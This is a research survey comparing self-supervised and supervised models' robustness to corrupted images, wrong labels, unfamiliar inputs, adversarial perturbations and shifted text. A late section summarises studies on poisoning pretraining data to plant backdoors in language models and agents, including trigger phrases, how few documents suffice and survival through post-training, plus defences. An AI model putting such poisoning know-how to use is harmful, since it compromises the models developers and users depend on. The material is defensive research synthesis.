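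It is harder to tell what DINOv3's lead on ImageNet-C means in practice, because the benchmark's images are damaged artificially. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well artificial damage predicts real failures, using 44 classifiers and images rephotographed from a screen or a print. For each classifier, they ranked the images by how badly artificial damage affected them. The most vulnerable fifth contained 67% of the failures on mildly degraded screen photographs and 45% of those on mildly degraded prints, compared with 58% and 36% when they ranked the images by the classifier's confidence on the originals. Under the worst printing and camera conditions, artificial damage predicted failures hardly better than chance.

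### Cameras, satellites and hospitals

Renditions and sketches of ImageNet categories are common on the web, so a model trained on billions of web images has probably seen many like them. A fairer test of robustness uses images that are less common on the web. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* includes three such collections: wildlife photographs from automatic cameras in new places, satellite images from other regions and times, and tissue slides from other hospitals.

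That study tested seven large models, including CLIP and GPT-4o, giving them only the category names. They averaged 82.3% on five simpler datasets with controlled shifts and 32.2% on the three real-world collections. Ordinary networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on labelled examples of each task averaged 67.0% on the real-world collections.

This comparison is unfair to the large models, because the ordinary networks had labelled examples to learn from. Even so, the larger CLIP model identified only 13.7% of the animals, and on the tissue slides, which have only two possible answers, it scored 50.0%, no better than chance. GPT-4o did much better on the animals, at 51.8%, but reached only 58.1% on the slides. Both models are now old, and the study gives no results for newer ones.

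Fairer comparisons had similar results. Ruan and colleagues tested CLIP's features on wildlife photographs, and Shi and colleagues tested self-supervised encoders on tissue slides and satellite images. Neither group found a consistent advantage over ordinary supervised training.

Simpler measures, such as altering the training images, can matter as much. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, a small pretrained network averaged 61.6% accuracy on the real-world datasets. Training it with AutoAugment, an automatically chosen set of image alterations, raised this to 70.3%. A pretrained vision transformer trained without those alterations averaged 70.9%.

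If the training images matter most, the obvious way to improve a model for a specialised field is to pretrain it on images from that field. Siméoni and colleagues applied DINOv3's method to satellite images, and the resulting model outperformed earlier approaches on such images. They measured accuracy, so the result doesn't show that the model would work as well in a region missing from its training data.

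## Self-supervised tasks as an aid to labelled training and to adaptation

The 2019 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, which introduced the claim about robustness, mostly avoided the problem of comparing models trained on different pictures. In its main experiments, the team trained every network on the same labelled pictures and gave some networks an extra self-supervised task.

### Predicting rotations alongside labels

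The additional task was to recognise how far a picture had turned. A program rotated each training image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. One output of the network classified the image as usual, and another predicted the angle of each copy. The loss was

L(x, y) = CE(y, p(x)) + 0.5 · ¼ Σᵣ CE(r, q(Rᵣ(x)))

Here x is the image, y is its label, and p(x) gives the network's predicted probabilities for the categories. Rᵣ(x) is the image rotated by angle r, and q gives the predicted probabilities for the four angles. CE, the cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer. If the network gives the true label a probability of 0.9 and the true angle of each rotated image a probability of 0.5, the label adds 0.11 to the loss and the angles add 0.35.

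Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this task makes the network learn shape. A patch of stripes may be enough to recognise a zebra, but it doesn't show whether the zebra is upside down. To determine that, the network has to find the legs or head, which may still be recognisable when noise has ruined the texture.

They tested this mainly on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories.

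| Test on CIFAR-10 | Labels only | Labels and rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 94.7% | 95.5% |
| Accuracy on damaged images | 72.3% | 76.9% |
| Accuracy under attack, after adversarial training | 44.8% | 50.4% |
| Average error after training on wrong labels | 27.4% | 21.8% |

Accuracy on damaged images rose by more than 11 points for both Gaussian noise and glass blur, and fell only for JPEG compression, where the drop was slight. Accuracy under attack rose by 5.6 points, but by only 1.2 points with a stronger starting defence.

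NeurIPS reviewers asked why rotation helped. After reading the reply from Hendrycks and colleagues, one was "still unclear why predicting rotations improves robustness and uncertainty" and asked for tests of other self-supervised tasks. Another thought the method worked by adding more varied pictures, but an experiment in the paper's appendix counts against this. When the team added rotated pictures to ordinary labelled training without training the model to predict the angle, accuracy on damaged images fell from 72.3% to 63.7%. The benefit therefore comes from predicting the angle, but the experiment doesn't show that rotation is better than other tasks.

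The benefit also depends on the network. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, added the rotation task to two versions of a 26-layer network that differed in how they rescale signals between layers. Under the most severe damage, the task cut the average error of one version from 34.6% to 33.3%, while the other's stayed at about 46.5%. The rescaling method therefore mattered far more than the rotation task. Hendrycks and colleagues used the rescaling method that did worse here and still saw a clear gain, but their network was larger and their average included milder damage.

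### Wrong labels

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by replacing between 0% and 100% of the labels with random ones, in steps of ten percentage points, and averaging the results. The network trained only on predicting rotation for 100 passes through the pictures, then on both rotation and the noisy labels for 40. The rotation angles are always correct because the program sets them when it turns the pictures, so part of the training signal stays reliable however bad the labels are.

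The method also worked alongside a correction technique that uses a small set of trusted labels. With 5% trusted labels and the rotation task, the average error was 10.5%, compared with 11.6% with twice as many trusted labels and no rotation task. But when all the labels were correct, the rotation method's error was 1.3 points higher than ordinary training's. Longer fine-tuning would have closed this gap but made the network fit more of the wrong labels, so part of the method's advantage may come from stopping early.

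An experiment with chest X-rays seems to contradict the claim. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three pretrained networks of the same design on 15,000 X-rays, with some labels deliberately wrong. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with a finding than to a random patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

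| Pretraining | Correct labels | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 86.4% | 80.7% |
| DINOv2 | 89.0% | 80.3% |
| DINOv3 | 90.3% | 77.9% |

DINOv3 fell from first place to last as label noise increased. The study is good evidence that self-supervised pretraining doesn't guarantee resistance to wrong labels, but the ranking is less certain. The network pretrained on ImageNet labels scored about 77% at 20% noise and 81% at 40%. More noise shouldn't raise the score, so scores probably vary by several points between training runs. One condition, atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), also accounts for more than two fifths of the difference in average loss between DINOv3 and the ImageNet network. DINOv3 lost 33.9 points on it, while the ImageNet network lost 1.2.

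The noise was also harsher than "40%" suggests. According to the study's methods section, the researchers removed 40% of the positive labels and turned 10% of the negative ones positive. For a finding present in 20 of 1,000 patients, this leaves 12 correct positive labels among 98 false ones. (A figure caption in the study describes the noise as symmetric, which would be harsher still.)

Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained on the same pictures that they later used for classification, and kept the rotation task during fine-tuning. In the X-ray study, DINOv3 had learned from web photographs, and wrong labels could change all of its weights during fine-tuning, with no other task to counteract them. Hendrycks and colleagues also compared their method with training from scratch, while the X-ray study compared several kinds of pretraining with one another but not with training from scratch.

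Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth's *Pre-Train To Gain* (2025) helps show which differences matter. They pretrained a network with SimCLR on the CIFAR-10 images themselves, then fine-tuned it for ten passes using only the noisy labels.

| Wrong labels | From scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet | SimCLR on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.3% | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| 40% | 73.0% | 81.9% | 82.8% |
| 80% | 27.3% | 33.7% | 57.2% |

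Keeping a self-supervised task during fine-tuning is therefore not essential. Pretraining on the right images seems to matter more, at least when many labels are wrong. SimCLR also raised accuracy when the mistakes came from real annotators, from 72.7% to 78.7% on a version of CIFAR-10 with about 40% wrong labels.

The team's experiment with satellite images is closer to the X-ray study. With 40% wrong labels, a network that started from DINOv2's published weights fell from 96.8% to 92.9% after full fine-tuning. A network pretrained on the satellite images with the original DINO method fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%. When DINOv2's encoder was frozen, the drop was also smaller, from 94.4% to 92.6%, which suggests that wrong labels do more harm when they can change the encoder. But pretraining on the satellite images was not always better, since a masked autoencoder pretrained on them reached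 92.2% with the noisy labels, slightly below DINOv2.

Self-supervised pretraining on a task's own images also requires enough of them. On a segmentation task with about 1,500 training images, ImageNet weights did much better than self-supervised pretraining on those images alone, and combining the two worked best. A hospital with doubtful labels might therefore start from published weights, continue self-supervised training on its own X-rays and only then use the labels. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues did no pretraining on X-rays, so their result isn't evidence against this procedure.

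### Adapting to new conditions

A self-supervised task can also help after training, because it needs no label for a new picture. Sun and colleagues use this in a method called test-time training. They first train a network to predict both labels and rotations. When a new picture arrives, a program rotates it, and the network takes ten training steps on the rotation task alone, changing the layers that the two tasks share. The network then classifies the picture, and the changes are discarded.

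In the online version, the network takes one training step on each picture and keeps the changes for the next one. The table shows average accuracy over 15 kinds of image damage, each at its highest severity.

| Method | Damaged CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 65.4% | 13.4% |
| Labels and rotation | 66.7% | 14.4% |
| Test-time training | 69.0% | 16.4% |
| Online test-time training | 79.6% | 33.7% |

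Accuracy on undamaged ImageNet pictures stayed at about 69% throughout. The large gains came from the online version, which saw thousands of pictures with the same kind of damage. On ImageNet-C, its accuracy was still rising after 50,000 pictures. The online version also coped with noise that gradually got worse, but Sun and colleagues did not test sudden changes, such as a car entering a tunnel.

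Their work also gives a partial answer to the reviewers' question about why rotation helps. A small training step on the rotation task changes the classification loss by approximately

Δl_class ≈ −η ⟨∇l_class, ∇l_rotation⟩

where η is the step size and each ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which changing the shared weights raises that loss fastest. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when the gradients point in broadly similar directions. In that case, a step that improves the prediction of the angle also improves the classification. Over 75 sets of damaged pictures, the inner product correlated strongly with the gain from test-time training (r = 0.93). Computing it takes the true label, however, so it can explain a gain afterwards but can't tell a user in advance whether the method will work.

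Predicting rotation is a poor training task for some images. In a test on video frames, test-time training raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6% but did not improve it on aeroplanes. An aeroplane against a plain sky can look upright at any angle, and black borders on many of the frames revealed the angle. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) instead trains the model to reconstruct hidden patches, a task that doesn't depend on the image having a clear upright orientation.

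Researchers can also adapt a model before it goes into use. *Self-Soupervision* (Fuller, Green and Shelhamer, 2026) builds on "model soups", in which researchers fine-tune several copies of a model in different ways and average their weights. The averaged model takes no more computation to run than a single model. *Self-Soupervision* adds a self-supervised stage before the fine-tuning, and this stage can use unlabelled pictures of the new conditions.

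The researchers started with a masked autoencoder and continued its training, without labels, on half of the damaged test pictures in four separate runs. They fine-tuned each of the four models in four ways on labelled ImageNet pictures, averaged all 16 models, and tested the average on the other half of the damaged pictures. LAION-C is a newer collection of pictures with different kinds of damage.

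| Training before averaging | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | LAION-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 79.1% | 30.9% | 22.1% |
| Self-supervision on ordinary ImageNet, then labels | 79.1% | 32.3% | 22.9% |
| Self-supervision on ImageNet-C, then labels | 79.0% | 35.7% | 23.3% |
| Self-supervision on LAION-C, then labels | 78.9% | 32.6% | 29.5% |

Training on unlabelled images with the same types of corruption as the test added 3.4 points on ImageNet-C and 6.6 on LAION-C. Images with other types of corruption added less than half a point, so the method adapts a model to known conditions but does little for unforeseen ones. Averaging the models also contributed a lot, since all 16 averaged together scored 4.3 points higher than the best single model trained on ImageNet-C images, which scored 31.4%.

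Preparing in advance and adapting during use can work together. A standard adaptation method, which makes the model's predictions more confident as it processes test pictures, raised the ImageNet-C score from 35.7% to 37.5%. The labels-only soup reached just 32.7% with the same method. A factory that has installed a new camera can easily collect unlabelled pictures from it, but a developer who doesn't know where a model will be used has no such pictures.

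### Recognising unfamiliar images

When an input belongs to none of the categories a model knows, adapting to it is pointless, and the model should flag it instead. Hendrycks and colleagues also used the rotation task for this. A network that has learned which way up cats and lorries go will often misjudge the angle of an unfamiliar object. They scored each picture by combining this error with the classifier's uncertainty. AUROC, here the chance that an unfamiliar picture scores higher than a familiar one, rose from 91.4% to 96.2% on average. The gain was 9.5 points for pictures of textures but only 3.7 for CIFAR-100, whose small photographs of other objects look most like CIFAR-10.

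In a harder test, they trained a network on one CIFAR-10 category and tested whether it could flag images from the other nine. The self-supervised network scored 90.1%, against 87.3% for a supervised network whose training also included a large collection of outliers. Combining the two methods raised the score to 95.6%. The self-supervised network did worse than the supervised one on aeroplanes (77.5% against 87.6%), a category that was also difficult for test-time training.

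On 30 ImageNet categories, the self-supervised approach scored 85.7% and the supervised one 56.1%. Predicting rotation alone scored 65.3%. Most of the remaining gain came from also predicting how far a picture had shifted, and from an attention mechanism that helps the network compare distant parts of the picture.

Later tests used more categories and more difficult outliers. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared nearly 40 methods on all 1,000 ImageNet categories and found that none was best overall. The rotation method scored 90.0% on the easier sets of unfamiliar pictures and 76.5% on the harder ones. All the methods had trouble when the familiar pictures could also be damaged. If dogs are a familiar category, a useful detector shouldn't flag a blurry picture of a dog as unknown.

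Since then, large pretrained encoders have made an additional task less necessary. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), DINOv2's features gave better detection than previous approaches, even without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ImageNet's labels made detection worse on three of four test sets, perhaps because training with labels encourages a model to learn only the details that separate known categories.

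The newest test shows that the detection of unfamiliar pictures still needs much improvement. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 pictures from ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 categories. One, labelled in ImageNet as an electric ray, shows a Denison barb, a small striped fish. The researchers combined eight classifiers with 21 ways of scoring unfamiliarity, and set each threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of the pictures that do belong to an ImageNet category.

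With a linear probe on DINOv3's frozen encoder, the best detector still accepted 64.4% of the outliers. It judged each picture by how far its representation lay from those of the training pictures. For ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet's labels, the figure was 80.2%. DINOv3 is also far larger and learned from far more pictures, so self-supervision may not explain the whole difference. No combination accepted fewer than 51%, even when models trained on captions were included and given lists of categories outside ImageNet. These outliers are unusually hard. They had already fooled the people who checked ImageNet's labels, and more than half belong to a category closely related to the one on their label, such as a different breed of dog.

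## Resistance to adversarial inputs and poisoned training data

An attacker can search for a model's weaknesses and deliberately cause errors, either by altering its inputs or by tampering with its training data. Unlabelled data can help against altered inputs, but it also gives attackers more chances to tamper with training.

### Training against the worst case

An attacker can change a model's answer with a tiny alteration to an image because the alteration can cover every pixel. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 150,528 colour values in a 224-by-224 image by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, then adds up the results. If an attacker changes each value by 1/255 in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by 5.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change the score by about 0.015.

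Adversarial training prepares a model for such changes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimax problem:

min_θ E [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ is the model's weights, x is an image, y is its label and L is the loss. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change δ that raises the loss most. The outer part is the problem of choosing weights that minimize the average (E) of this worst-case loss.

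Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training approximates it by changing the image in several small steps that raise the loss, and bringing it back within the limit whenever it goes beyond it. Mądry and colleagues repeated this search from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The searches ended at different altered images with very similar losses, which suggests that images with a much higher loss are hard to find this way. With ten search steps before every update, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation, and the team found that the network also has to be larger. Their model classified 46% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack.

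If the worst-case loss is close to zero, no change in S can fool the model. This guarantee doesn't cover changes outside S, such as rotating the picture.

### Why more data helps

Adversarial training also needs more examples than ordinary training. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a simple kind of data, whatever the training algorithm, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. A basic version of the data has two classes and d features. Each feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with so much noise that a single feature is almost useless. A simple classifier sets its weights by averaging the labelled examples, and the noise leaves a small error in each weight. These errors mostly cancel out on an ordinary input, but an attacker can exploit all of them at once. Averaging over more examples makes the errors smaller.

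If n₀ examples are enough for a classifier that is usually right on ordinary inputs, resisting an attack of size ε takes, up to a constant factor,

n ≈ n₀ · ε² · √(d/n₀)

With ε = 0.25 and d a million times n₀, this is about 60 times as many examples.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that the extra examples don't need human labels. A classifier trained on the first n₀ examples can label the rest. If it is right two times out of three, its mistakes cancel half of its correct labels. The average then points in the same direction as it would with correct labels, at a third of the length, and adding more examples still reduces the noise.

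To test this on images, they trained an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, used it to label 500,000 others, and then did adversarial training on the whole set. The attacks below could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, labelled pictures only | 84.9% | 55.4% |
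| Adversarial, after pretraining on a larger labelled collection | 87.1% | 57.4% |
| Adversarial, with 500,000 machine-labelled pictures | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary, with the same 500,000 pictures | 96.4% | 0% |

The last row shows that the extra pictures gave no protection without adversarial training. On a set of house-number photographs, adding 531,000 pictures without their labels raised accuracy under attack by 4 to 10 points, and using the true labels added at most one more point.

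This is semi-supervised learning, since the first classifier needs labels. The extra pictures used for CIFAR-10 were also unusually suitable, because they came from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 was drawn from. In the paper's theory, if only a fraction α of the unlabelled examples is relevant, the number of relevant examples needed grows by a factor of 1/α. Hendrycks and colleagues got a smaller gain the same year without extra pictures, by adding the rotation task to adversarial training.

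Results from that period need some caution, because a weak attack can make a defence look strong. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), researchers later retested more than 50 defended models with a standard set of attacks and found that most had been overrated by more than 10 points.

More data has helped since then, but it hasn't solved the problem. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) trained hundreds of models on CIFAR-10 and concluded that reaching human performance by scaling up would take an impractical amount of computation. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* that accuracy on altered images also levels off near 90%, partly because some of those images fool people too. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, for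 some simple models, more data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models' errors on unaltered inputs.

### Adversarial training without labels

The minimax problem contains a label, y, but a self-supervised loss can take its place. In adversarial contrastive learning, the attacker's change makes two copies of the same image hard to match. A simple version is

min_θ E [ max_{δ ∈ S} ℓ(x₁ + δ, x₂) ]

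where x₁ and x₂ are two altered copies of one image and ℓ is a contrastive loss such as InfoNCE. The encoder learns to give both copies similar representations even after the worst change the search can find. Another approach has two stages. It first trains an encoder in the ordinary way, then uses adversarial training to transfer what that encoder learned to a second, more robust one.

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) reviews work on self-supervised adversarial training and concludes that it still falls short of supervised adversarial training. One group it cites attributes the gap to the strong image alterations used in contrastive learning, and reports results comparable to the supervised method after varying those alterations during training. Most of the experiments used small datasets such as CIFAR-10. Larger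 experiments are difficult because repeating the attacker's search throughout a large pretraining run would multiply an already huge amount of computation.

### Seven self-supervised encoders under attack

Most published encoders have had no adversarial training, so a more practical comparison is between ordinary self-supervised and supervised models. Çağatan and colleagues tested seven self-supervised encoders and a supervised one, all ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. They added linear probes to the self-supervised encoders and ran 34 attacks on each model. Some attacks compute a separate change for each image, and others compute a single change meant to work on many images.

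The last two columns show accuracy under a 20-step version of the search used in adversarial training. The study lists the limits as 0.25 and 1, evidently in units of 1/255.

| Encoder | Ordinary accuracy | Average over 34 attacks | Limit of 0.25 | Limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 | 74.6% | 40.5% | 42.4% | 1.1% |
| BYOL | 74.6% | 38.9% | 39.6% | 0.7% |
| VICReg | 71.3% | 37.0% | 42.4% | 1.5% |
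| Barlow Twins | 71.2% | 36.5% | 42.4% | 1.5% |
| Supervised | 76.1% | 34.5% | 35.3% | 0.4% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 34.2% | 25.7% | 0.2% |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 32.6% | 26.5% | 0.2% |
| SimCLR | 68.9% | 32.1% | 26.6% | 0.3% |

Three of the seven self-supervised models scored below the supervised model on average on ImageNet, although Çağatan and colleagues say that the self-supervised models were consistently more robust. The average depends on which attacks the researchers chose. One attack that changes a single pixel left the supervised model at 73.3%, and another attack reduced every model to 0%. MoCoV3's lead over the supervised model came mostly from attacks that apply the same change to many images (47.8% against 38.0%). Its lead was smaller on attacks tailored to each image (34.0% against 31.4%).

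None of these encoders is as robust as an adversarially trained model. Changes limited to 0.25, which is less than one colour step in an ordinary image file, cut the supervised model's accuracy by more than half. At a limit of one full step, all eight models had close to zero accuracy. The adversarially trained model of Carmon and colleagues still classified 62.5% of pictures correctly at a limit of eight steps, though this was on CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories.

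The details of a method affected robustness more than whether it used labels. MoCoV3 and SimCLR both use InfoNCE, but were at opposite ends of the robustness ranking. Within the MoCo family, the share of accuracy lost under attack fell from 71% in the first version to 52% in the second and 46% in the third. The researchers attribute much of this improvement to the small extra networks that later versions add during training. These results are also evidence against an earlier theory that contrastive methods are especially fragile because they spread representations evenly apart. Replacing a ResNet with a vision transformer made DINO more robust but MoCoV3 less robust.

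On other image-recognition datasets, all seven self-supervised encoders did better under attack than the supervised one when the researchers trained only a linear classifier, averaging 32.4% to 40.3% against 31.2%. Fine-tuning the encoders narrowed the difference. For attacks tailored to each image, the rank correlation between a model's vulnerability on ImageNet and on the new task fell from 0.79 with a linear classifier to 0.12 after fine-tuning. For attacks that apply one change to many images, it stayed above 0.8.

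The advantage mostly faded in tasks that involve locating objects. In segmentation with frozen encoders, every model lost around three quarters of its score, and the self-supervised ones finished at 18.8 to 20.5, against 16.5 for the supervised one. In one test of detecting people, four self-supervised encoders did better than the supervised one and three did worse. On the broader COCO detection test, all seven did better, though SimCLR only barely. The parts added for each task probably have weaknesses that a better encoder doesn't remove.

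Zimmerli and colleagues found a similarly modest advantage under visible changes that were not tailored to each model, such as coloured shapes laid over a picture. Across 36 models, the changes turned 28.4% of self-supervised models' correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 34.3% for supervised models. Model size made a larger difference, as a tenfold increase in parameters lowered this rate by about 13 percentage points. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest rate, 10.3%, but one supervised model had a rate of only 16.8%, so the averages partly reflect which models were in each group.

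### One encoder in many systems

Reusing an encoder saves money, but it also spreads the encoder's weaknesses to the systems that use it. Models built on a frozen encoder receive only its representation of an image. If an attacker can alter an image so that its representation matches that of a harmless one, none of these models can tell the two apart, and the attacker doesn't need to know what task they perform. If the encoder is public, the attacker can also study it in private before attacking a system that uses it.

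Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* that such an attack can also make a classifier choose the category the attacker wants. They attacked ten public encoders without knowing the eventual task, and in most settings the classifier chose that category for more than 95% of images. The average fell to 61% in the hardest combination of datasets. All the encoders were small networks trained on CIFAR-10, so the figures may not hold for larger ones.

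In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) tested larger systems and called the shared encoder a "single point of failure". Changing pixel values by at most 3 steps out of 255 reduced a small DINOv2 model's classification accuracy from 94.9% to 0%. Its score for finding matching photographs fell from 84.5 to 0.5, and its depth-estimation error rose more than tenfold. The classification and depth attacks used knowledge of the task, so PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about pictures, provided a better test of shared risk. The researchers attacked only its image encoder, and its accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 77.1% to 32.7% in the worst case.

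Adversarial fine-tuning can protect a reused encoder, but it often lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. In *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) cite an earlier defence that raised accuracy under attack from 35.6% to 62.3% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 82.0% to 68.7%. Their own system combines two adversarially fine-tuned encoders with a third trained only on clean local data, and gives more weight to whichever is more confident. This makes an attack designed for one public encoder less likely to fool the whole system. In tests with encoders from 11 training methods, average ordinary accuracy barely changed on two familiar datasets and rose by 28 percentage points on a dataset of house numbers. Much of that rise probably comes from training an encoder on the task's own data. The defence also assumes that the attacker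 works from a public encoder, and an attacker who can study the combined system is harder to stop.

Belousov and colleagues filtered the encoder's input without changing the encoder. Their filter reduces each colour channel to a few levels, spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels and blurs the result, which disrupts the attacker's precise pattern. With the filter, accuracy was 79.6% under the strongest of their three standard attacks. On ordinary pictures it was 90.8%, about four points below the unfiltered model. They report that the filter also helped against attackers who knew about it. A filter like this is easy to add to a system already in use, but it removes detail that some tasks need.

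### Poisoning through unreviewed data

Nobody reads all the text used for pretraining, and anyone can add text to many of the pages it comes from. Developers' filters mostly remove spam and badly written text, so a well-written planted page can pass. During self-supervised training, the model learns from that page as it would from any other, because learning any regularity in the data helps to lower the loss. If the planted behaviour appears only under rare conditions, the model also does as well on ordinary tests as it would have without the planted text.

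In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis showed that poisoned training data can compromise contrastive models like CLIP, which are trained on captioned web images. Tampering with about 300 of 3 million image–caption pairs was enough to plant a hidden behaviour, and tampering with as few as three could make a model misclassify a particular picture.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents whatever the size of the language model. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training text. The team pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make a model produce nonsense whenever a certain phrase appeared. The attack failed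 with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

For the largest model, 250 documents came to 0.00016% of the training tokens. An earlier study had assumed 0.1%, over 600 times as much text. Larger models may offset the dilution by learning more from each example. More training data therefore gives an attacker more places to plant text without requiring much more poisoned text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in fine-tuning, so the problem is not limited to self-supervised training.

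The experiment tested a simple behaviour, producing nonsense, and stopped before post-training. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a planted behaviour. Later work has tried to find out whether poisoned text reaches the training data and whether its effects last.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that text added by outsiders could reach the final training data through about 0.13% of crawled web pages. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of one large open dataset. The estimate comes from simulations with one set of published filters, and the leading companies may filter differently.

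Researchers trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor. In a base model with 1.3 billion parameters, this raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 points, but only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning on clean data. A model with 65 million parameters kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points, so the larger models kept less of the effect in this experiment.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite for models that operate a computer, where a harmful behaviour survived clean post-training and grew stronger as models went from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The results may differ because ordinary fine-tuning changes how a model answers everyday questions, including which company it prefers, but rarely affects a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. If so, post-training is a poor defence against this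 more dangerous kind of poisoning. Neither study tested models close in size to the leading ones.

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) groups defences by when they act. Before training, developers can search for suspicious examples and remove them. During training, they can favour reliable examples or limit the influence of doubtful ones. After training, they can use a small trusted dataset to look for planted behaviour and remove it with further training. Graf and colleagues suggest treating text from outside contributors separately from the rest of a page, and being more careful with pages that anyone can edit anonymously.

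Removing suspicious data may not be enough, since *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poisoning can survive such defences. Souly and colleagues point out that defenders have one advantage because an attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first. Developers can then inspect both the data and the finished model, if they have kept the data and know what kind of behaviour to look for.

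## Reliability of language models outside familiar text

Language models can also fail when nobody is attacking them, such as when a user words a question unusually, adds an irrelevant detail, or asks about something that rarely appears in the training text.

### Reviews and captions from new sources

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, compared 13 models on seven text datasets. They split or paired the datasets to train each model on one source and test it on another. For example, a model might learn to tell positive from negative film reviews using long reviews by ordinary viewers on IMDb, then be tested on short remarks by professional critics from SST-2.

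The simplest model, a bag of words, ignores word order. Other models use word2vec or GloVe vectors, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers. These vectors are the input to a small network trained with labels. BERT and RoBERTa are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and their developers pretrained the whole network to fill in hidden words.

| Model | Trained on IMDb, tested on IMDb | Trained on IMDb, tested on SST-2 | Trained on SST-2, tested on SST-2 | Trained on SST-2, tested on IMDb |
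|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 85.9% | 78.3% | 80.6% | 73.9% |
| LSTM network with word2vec | 89.9% | 63.7% | 87.5% | 78.0% |
| Convolutional network with word2vec | 91.0% | 83.0% | 85.3% | 81.0% |
| BERT Base | 91.8% | 87.6% | 91.9% | 87.5% |
| BERT Large | 92.9% | 88.6% | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| RoBERTa | 94.3% | 91.0% | 95.6% | 92.8% |

Higher accuracy on familiar text doesn't explain the whole advantage. The convolutional network and BERT Base were less than a point apart on IMDb, but BERT Base was 4.6 points better on SST-2. Model size doesn't explain it either, since BERT Large lost about as much accuracy as BERT Base in one direction and slightly more in the other. RoBERTa, which was trained on more text than BERT, lost the least accuracy of the three.

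The gap was widest when models judged how similar two sentences were. The LSTM trained on image captions scored 75.7 on them but only 38.3 on video captions, while RoBERTa's score stayed at 94. But when RoBERTa was trained on headlines, its score fell from 91.3 on headlines to 75.5 on pairs of paraphrased news sentences.

The pretrained transformers were also better at flagging unfamiliar text. With the threshold set to catch 95% of it, BERT Base wrongly flagged 33% of ordinary reviews, and the LSTM wrongly flagged 92%.

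These results support pretraining, but they don't compare self-supervised learning with labelled learning. Word2vec and GloVe, like the transformers, learned from unlabelled text, and GloVe was trained on 840 billion tokens, far more than BERT's roughly 3 billion. The transformers had a different design, and their whole network was pretrained instead of only the word vectors.

### Altered versions of known problems

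A modern chatbot has learned from so many kinds of writing that researchers can't easily find a new kind to test it on. Researchers more often test models on altered versions of problems they can solve.

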